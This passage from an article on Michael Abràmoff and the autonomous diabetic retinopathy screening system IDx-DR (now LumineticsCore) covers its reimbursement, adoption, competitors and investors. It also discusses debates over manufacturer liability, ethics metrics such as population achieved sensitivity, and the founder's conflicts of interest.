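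The decision also created a new class of device with its own rules. Makers must report accuracy with confidence intervals, test the product under realistic conditions, supply a training programme and set out in advance which software changes need a new review. Because IDx had done much of the regulatory work, competitors can use a simpler procedure and show that their product is equivalent to one already on the market.

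On 12 June 2018, a University of Iowa diabetes clinic in Coralville became the first in the country to use the system on patients, according to University of Iowa Health Care's *UI-developed technology diagnoses leading cause of blindness*. The clinic had about 7,200 patient visits a year.

### Getting paid, and getting patients examined

American insurers usually require a billing code before they will pay for a test. In 2018 no code existed for a retinal exam that no physician reads, and Abràmoff told Retinal Physician that IDx was still discussing payment with insurers. The largest expense was the camera, which IDx could provide to get a clinic started.

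The American Medical Association's coding panel accepted a new billing code in 2019, now numbered 92229. Robeznieks, in *This ophthalmologist is doing health care AI the right way*, put the cost of an IDx-DR exam at that time at $30 to $50, compared with $220 for a specialist's. Payment by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, took longer. The Digital Diagnostics newsroom lists a proposed Medicare rule in August 2020 that would allow payment, and a statement in November 2021 thanking the Medicare agency for improving access. In 2020 the exam also began to count towards the quality measures used to judge US health plans, which gave insurers their own reason to encourage it.

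A cheap and accurate test is of little use if patients still don't get examined, or don't see a specialist after a positive result. The best evidence that an autonomous system can get more patients examined comes from a randomised trial called ACCESS. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that the system in this trial raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye exam to 100 percent. Offering the exam during a visit the patient is already making ought to have this effect. However, the FDA authorised IDx-DR only for people aged 22 and over, and older patients may miss appointments for different reasons.

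*AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026), from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, reported that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend their follow-up appointment with a specialist. This supports AI screening in general rather than IDx-DR. Digital Diagnostics also lists a 2023 study in Bangladesh in which autonomous AI raised the productivity of medical staff by 40 percent. None of these results measures whether fewer people went blind, which would take a large study and many years.

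The company has meanwhile worked on smaller equipment. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a trial of LumineticsGo, a version for a cheaper handheld camera that takes one photograph per eye instead of two. The trial ran at eight primary care sites from March to November 2023, and Digital Diagnostics paid for it too. The paper describes the trial as preregistered, but it was registered on 29 March, after enrolment began on 3 March.

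### Investors, a new name and a new chief executive

Abràmoff said that 54 investment banks called after the FDA's decision (Miller, 2018, *University of Iowa-born IDx lands $33 million venture capital support*). In September 2018 IDx raised $33 million from a group led by the venture capital firm 8VC. Another investor was Optum Ventures, part of the UnitedHealth insurance group, and Abràmoff expected it to connect IDx with tens of thousands of healthcare providers.

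He also expected this to be the "first and last round", with a stock market listing in 2019 or 2020. Instead, the company raised another $75 million in August 2022, in a round led by the investment firm KKR. This brought the total from investors, including the angel money, to about $130 million.

In August 2020 the company, by then calling itself Digital Diagnostics, bought 3Derm Systems, which worked on skin disease. It renamed IDx-DR LumineticsCore in March 2023 and has since put the new name into old announcements. Digital Diagnostics' *Surge of growth has IDx build new executive team* (December 2019) already calls the product LumineticsCore, so the company's archive isn't a reliable guide to the original wording.

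Seamans was chairman and chief executive from 2011 to 2018. Abràmoff, until then president, had become chief executive by November 2018, when he first appears with that title in the newsroom list. On 9 December 2019 he handed the job to John Bertrand, a former executive at the medical records company Epic Systems, and became executive chairman, a post he still held in 2026.

The biographies that call him chief executive are out of date. Vator's *Michael D Abramoff*, for example, comes from a profile created in September 2019, when he held the job. Abràmoff told McKeough that he "learned early on" that he wanted someone else to be chief executive, because his talents lay elsewhere. That fits most of the company's history, except for the year or so when he did the job himself.

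The title of co-founder is more misleading. The Gazette calls both Bertrand and Seth Rainford, the company's president, co-founders, but Bertrand joined nine years after the company was founded. Digital Diagnostics added "co-founder" to the titles of some executives in January 2022 to recognise their contribution.

### How widely clinics use it, and the competition

Adoption was slow at first. In spring 2019, a year after authorisation, Abràmoff would say only that IDx had "more than eight" contracts, and later that year Robeznieks counted about 20 organisations using the system. By 2026 it was in hundreds of US clinics, according to McKeough. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review from the same year, puts the number at more than 1,000, citing the manufacturer. The two figures may measure different things, for example clinics now using the system and clinics that have ever installed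 it.

McKeough also credits the system with helping to prevent visual loss and improve outcomes in over 50,000 people. That figure is more likely a count of people tested or flagged than of people whose sight the system saved. At the trial's rates, about 10,000 of every 50,000 people tested would have had more than mild disease, and many of those would have kept their sight for years without treatment.

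LumineticsCore now has competitors. In 2020, Eyenuk's EyeArt became the second system of its kind to get FDA clearance. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Autonomous diabetic retinopathy screening system*, EyeArt also reports whether the disease already threatens the patient's sight. A third system, AEYE-DS from AEYE Health, received clearance in November 2022. In April 2024 it became the first fully autonomous system cleared for a handheld camera, a market that Digital Diagnostics was trying to reach with LumineticsGo.

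AEYE Health reported that its portable screening device had a sensitivity of 92 to 93 percent and a specificity of 89 to 94 percent, and gave a result for more than 99 percent of patients, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA clears AI device for portable diabetic retinopathy screening*. In August 2026, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues published three validation studies of the device, with over 1,200 patients, in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Several of the researchers work for AEYE Health. The device's figures look better than those from the 2017 trial, but each company tested its own product on its own patients, so determining which system is more accurate would require a trial of both on the same people.

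## Policy work and public positions on diagnostic AI

Abràmoff's policy work began in 2010, when he took his plan for an autonomous system to the FDA. The agency did not support it, according to AIwire's *From ‘Retinator’ to Visionary* (2019), a report of a talk he gave at Iowa. He spent the next eight years discussing with the FDA how to test such a system. He also lobbied other health authorities, some of whose procedures assumed that a human would make the diagnosis.

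### Public roles since 2017

In October 2017 Abràmoff took part in two congressional briefings organised by the Science Coalition, a group of more than 50 research universities. The panellists presented their findings and discussed how hard it is to get research funded. The briefings were not committee hearings, though local news called them testimony.

In November 2018, seven months after the FDA authorised IDx-DR, Abràmoff spoke at a Federal Trade Commission hearing about real-world uses of AI and predictive analytics. In 2019 he founded the AI Healthcare Coalition, which works on medical AI policy. He was its executive secretary in 2023, but it is unclear whether he still held the post in 2026. It is hard to trace a particular law or rule to any of these activities.

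The Collaborative Community on Ophthalmic Imaging, formed in 2019, brings FDA officials together with clinicians, companies and patient groups. In March 2020 it set up a working group on principles for AI with Abràmoff as chair, and it still listed him as chair in July 2026. *Foundational Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Utilizing Ophthalmic Images* (Abramoff, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) sets out the group's views on how developers should design, test and monitor software that analyzes images of the eye. The paper appeared in print in 2022. Three of its authors worked at the FDA, but it carries a disclaimer that it should not be taken as the agency's policy.

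### The "Retinator" editorial

Abràmoff says he learned from a 2010 editorial to approach critics early. According to Digital Diagnostics' summary of his Retina Times interview, the editorial jokingly called him "The Retinator" and predicted that his research would eliminate jobs and make diagnosis less accurate.

The editorial is almost certainly Ophthalmology Times' *Revenge of the machines*, in which Peter McDonnell discussed Abràmoff's 2010 comparison of two algorithms. It opens with jokes about *The Terminator*, and McDonnell was the magazine's chief medical editor, which fits AIwire's report that a "colleague-editor" invented the nickname. But the online text doesn't contain the word "Retinator", which may have appeared only in print or come up in conversation. The editorial also doesn't predict lost jobs or worse accuracy. McDonnell wrote that some ophthalmologists might fear that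 computers would replace human eyes, and added, "But I don't." He did wonder whether computers would make medicine less personal, but he welcomed the software, so the company's summary is wrong to present him as a critic.

Abràmoff told 20/20 Magazine that when he started web-based screening in 2000, fellow eye doctors complained it would take patients away from their practices. They later found that it brought them more referrals, because it detected disease in people who would otherwise not have been examined. In 2019, his Iowa colleague Milan Sonka asked whether he was cutting into his own "bread-and-butter". Abràmoff replied that physicians earn more from treatment than from diagnosis, and that his system would find more people to treat. This argument is more reassuring for surgeons and retina specialists than for people whose job is reading screening photographs.

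### Who is liable when the software is wrong

Abràmoff wrote *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020) with Danny Tobey, who worked at a law firm, and Danton Char, an anaesthesiologist and bioethicist at Stanford. They reviewed the literature on medical ethics and derived rules for evaluating autonomous systems, including one on liability. In the opening paragraph, they make liability part of the definition of an autonomous system, whose creator "assumes medical liability". However, a definition can't bind a court, and a system whose maker refused liability would still give patients a diagnosis that no doctor had checked.

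In The Ophthalmologist's *The Ethics of AI*, Abràmoff said that because the system decides as a doctor would, its manufacturer should assume liability "the way a doctor would". In the working-group paper, Abràmoff and colleagues add that family doctors order the test because they can't comfortably make this diagnosis themselves, so it may be unfair to hold them fully liable for it. The manufacturer's liability covers only proper use within the terms of the authorisation, and the clinic remains responsible for operating and maintaining the system.

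In his slides for a 2023 talk, posted by CalTRC (2024), Abràmoff assigns liability to the clinician when AI is assistive. The working group, however, allowed that the maker might share it. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts hold the human professional responsible in such cases. It also notes that doctors may one day face lawsuits for not using an accurate tool.

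The American Medical Association (AMA) likewise holds that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for harm arising directly from system failure or misdiagnosis, according to Robeznieks, in *Why health care AI can't replace medicine's human component*. It also recommends that they carry insurance, as *Current status and practical considerations of artificial intelligence use in screening* notes, and IDx bought malpractice cover for its system. Abramoff, Mortensen and Tava (2021), in *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that AMA policy now "required" the company to assume liability. But the AMA, a doctors' association, cannot impose this on a software company. Its members also benefit when liability moves from doctors to manufacturers.

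The rule's biggest weakness is that it is unclear what counts as a mistake. Abràmoff and colleagues concede that in a slow disease, nobody can usually say whether a single decision was right or wrong, because the outcome may take years to appear. They expect liability to depend on whether the system performs as claimed across many patients.

At the sensitivity found in the 2017 trial, the system should miss about 26 of 200 people with the disease. If it does miss 26, it has performed as claimed, and none of those patients has a legal claim under this standard. Chance alone would produce 35 or more misses less than 5 percent of the time, so a count that high would suggest a fault. But the clinic would rarely know the count, because patients with negative results don't go on to see a specialist. A doctor who misses a disease can't usually defend against a lawsuit by citing good average accuracy,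 so this is a weaker kind of liability than the analogy suggests.

The courts had not settled the question of liability by 2023 either. Saenz, Harned and colleagues, including Abràmoff, wrote in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (2023) that only lawsuits and precedent would bring real clarity. They described an analysis by legal scholars of eight situations in which a doctor uses such a system. The doctor might be liable in two of them, when a patient is harmed after the doctor ignores a correct, standard recommendation or follows a wrong, non-standard one. In experiments, people acting as jurors often excused the doctor in the second situation.

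Saenz and colleagues also noted that makers may buy insurance and negotiate a limit on their total liability to a hospital. Such a limit could leave the hospital paying part of the cost of a software error. A patient also has to prove that the software caused the harm. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), this is hard when a system is opaque, so a poor but opaque model may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand.

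Even so, the rule is better than leaving liability unsettled. A maker that has accepted liability in advance will find it harder to blame the family doctor, and an insurer has a reason to ask how often the system fails. Abràmoff's company also has a commercial reason to want the rule, since doctors are more likely to use a system if they aren't liable for its mistakes.

### Turning ethical principles into numbers

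Abràmoff's second position is that developers should measure how well a system meets ethical principles, which he calls "metrics for ethics". The working group used three principles from medical ethics: avoiding harm, equity (fairness between groups of patients) and autonomy (the patient's right to decide).

Its worked example combines a test's accuracy with the number of people who take it. Abramoff and colleagues define population achieved sensitivity (PAS) as the share of all cases in a population that a test finds:

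PAS = s·c·p₁ / (c·p₁ + (1 − c)·p₀)

Here, s is the test's sensitivity, c is the share of people who take it, p₁ is the rate of disease among those people, and p₀ is the rate among everyone else. The formula divides the cases found by all cases. If the disease is equally common in both groups, it reduces to s × c.

In the group's example, 15 percent of people with diabetes get their eye exam and the test has a sensitivity of 85 percent, so it detects only 13 percent of cases. Among 200 people with the eye disease, 30 would take the test and it would detect about 26. A test with a sensitivity of 75 percent would detect 90 if it reached 60 percent of people. This is a strong argument for putting a decent test in ordinary clinics instead of a slightly better one in a distant hospital.

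The example uses a very low attendance figure. Abràmoff told Robeznieks that studies put attendance at 15 to 50 percent, and at 50 percent the first test would find 85 of the 200 cases. But the disease may be more common among people who skip exams. If 30 percent of them have it, compared with 20 percent of those who attend, the result in the original example falls from 13 percent to 9 percent.

PAS does not count false alarms, so a program that flagged everybody would get the best possible score for its level of attendance. It also does not measure whether the people flagged receive treatment. Although the working group presents PAS as a measure of equity, a single figure for the whole population can hide unfairness. For two groups of equal size with the same rate of disease, PAS is about 43 percent if half of each group takes the test. It is still about 43 percent if 90 percent of one group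 and 10 percent of the other take it, though the test then finds 77 percent of cases in the first group and 9 percent in the second. Calculating PAS separately for each group would show this difference, and the working group does suggest using it for such comparisons.

Calculation also can't determine how much of one principle to give up for another. The working group looks for a "Pareto optimum", a balance at which improving adherence to one principle means reducing adherence to another. There are usually many such balances, and choosing among them is a moral judgement. Abràmoff and colleagues accept this and leave the choice to patients, doctors, regulators and others with a stake.

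Autonomy is the hardest of the three to measure, and the group offers no formula for it. Abràmoff and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Digital Diagnostics trains clinic staff to discuss the system with patients and attaches an "AI facts label" to the result, describing the algorithms and their accuracy. Counting the patients who received the label would be easy but would not show whether they had a real choice, particularly where refusing the software means going without an exam.

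### "Glamour AI"

Abràmoff uses "glamour AI" for technology that is exciting but doesn't improve patients' outcomes. "We shouldn't pay for it," he told an AMA meeting, as Robeznieks reported. In an undated interview with his company, Digital Diagnostics, he said glamour AI comes about when a developer starts with a clever algorithm and then looks for a medical problem to use it on. He thinks developers should start with what would help the patient and then ask whether AI has a part in it.

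The working group's best example of high accuracy in a study not leading to better care comes from breast cancer screening. The FDA cleared an assistive program after a study showed high accuracy compared with radiologists. Joshua Fenton and colleagues later studied its use in practice and found worse outcomes for women whose radiologists used it.

The evidence for IDx-DR is incomplete by the same standard, since neither its 2017 trial nor the later studies of completed exams and follow-up visits measured whether fewer people lost their sight. *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* argues more generally that an accurate autonomous model has little value if it doesn't improve outcomes across the health system, and that a positive result can shift costs onto patients or onto services that lack capacity.

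The working-group paper replies that the trial scored IDx-DR against a severity scale that earlier long-term studies had linked to vision loss and to the benefits of treatment. A system that places patients correctly on that scale has identified people whom treatment can help. A trial that followed patients until they lost sight would partly measure the decisions of the eye doctors who treated them. It would also have to prevent doctors from overruling the software, so some patients might miss treatment they needed.

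This is a good defence of using accuracy to authorise a device, but it is less convincing as evidence of benefit, because the link between the scale and saved sight holds only if flagged patients get treated. The working group warned against producing more diagnoses without access to treatment. Abràmoff nevertheless told the company interviewer that early randomised trials had "essentially eliminated" health inequities, a far stronger claim than a rise in completed exams can support.

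IDx-DR doesn't fit Abràmoff's description of glamour AI, since he started from a clinic full of healthy patients and worked towards the software. In June 2026 The Ophthalmologist called diabetic retinopathy screening the use of AI that had moved furthest from hype to practice.

In his 2026 interview with McKeough, Abràmoff still put patients' outcomes first but spent more time on how to reach patients. He said a medical company must satisfy its "near customers", such as investors, regulators, insurers and health systems, before it can reach patients, its "far customers". He described his goal as appropriate care for everyone who needs it, including people who never visit his clinic.

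### A founder who helps write the rules

The 2021 commentary discloses Abràmoff's financial interest, listing him as a founder, executive chairman, consultant, investor and shareholder of Digital Diagnostics. The company's biography of him, *The A-Eye Visionary*, includes the "liability implications" of autonomous AI in the intellectual property he brought together.

The conflict is clearest in the 2020 paper. Abràmoff and colleagues drew up rules for autonomous AI, applied them to IDx-DR and concluded that the rules explained its success with the FDA. But they had drawn on the same principles while taking the product through its trial and FDA review, so it was very unlikely to fail when judged by those rules.

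Parts of the working-group paper also favour the way IDx built and tested its software. It ranks reference standards, and the top level includes the kind IDx used in 2017, an established severity scale applied by an independent reading centre. The working group also prefers software made of separate lesion detectors, like IDx-DR, to "black box" networks. In the 2021 commentary, Abràmoff and his co-authors cite three studies on the dangers of black boxes, two of them by him or his Iowa colleagues.

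The choice of comparison figures is harder to defend. The working group states that ophthalmologists performing the diabetic eye exam reach a sensitivity of only 33 or 34 percent. The 2018 trial paper, which AIwire quotes, gave those two figures and a third, 73 percent. The working group's passage is about how accurate regulators should require such systems to be, and leaving out the highest figure makes the software's advantage look much larger.

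Some of these criticisms have good answers. An independent reading centre is a stricter test than a company's own experts, and the group did not require the top level for every product. Its members included two people from Google Health, who had good reason to object to rules written to suit IDx. Hardly anyone else in 2020 had taken an autonomous diagnostic system through the FDA, so without Abràmoff the group would have lacked the most relevant experience available.

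The conflict matters more if the rules have more influence. Abràmoff told the company interviewer that the FDA and the Medicare agency had both incorporated his ethical framework into their regulatory considerations. If he is right, people with no product to sell should at least set the accuracy thresholds and check the figures behind them.
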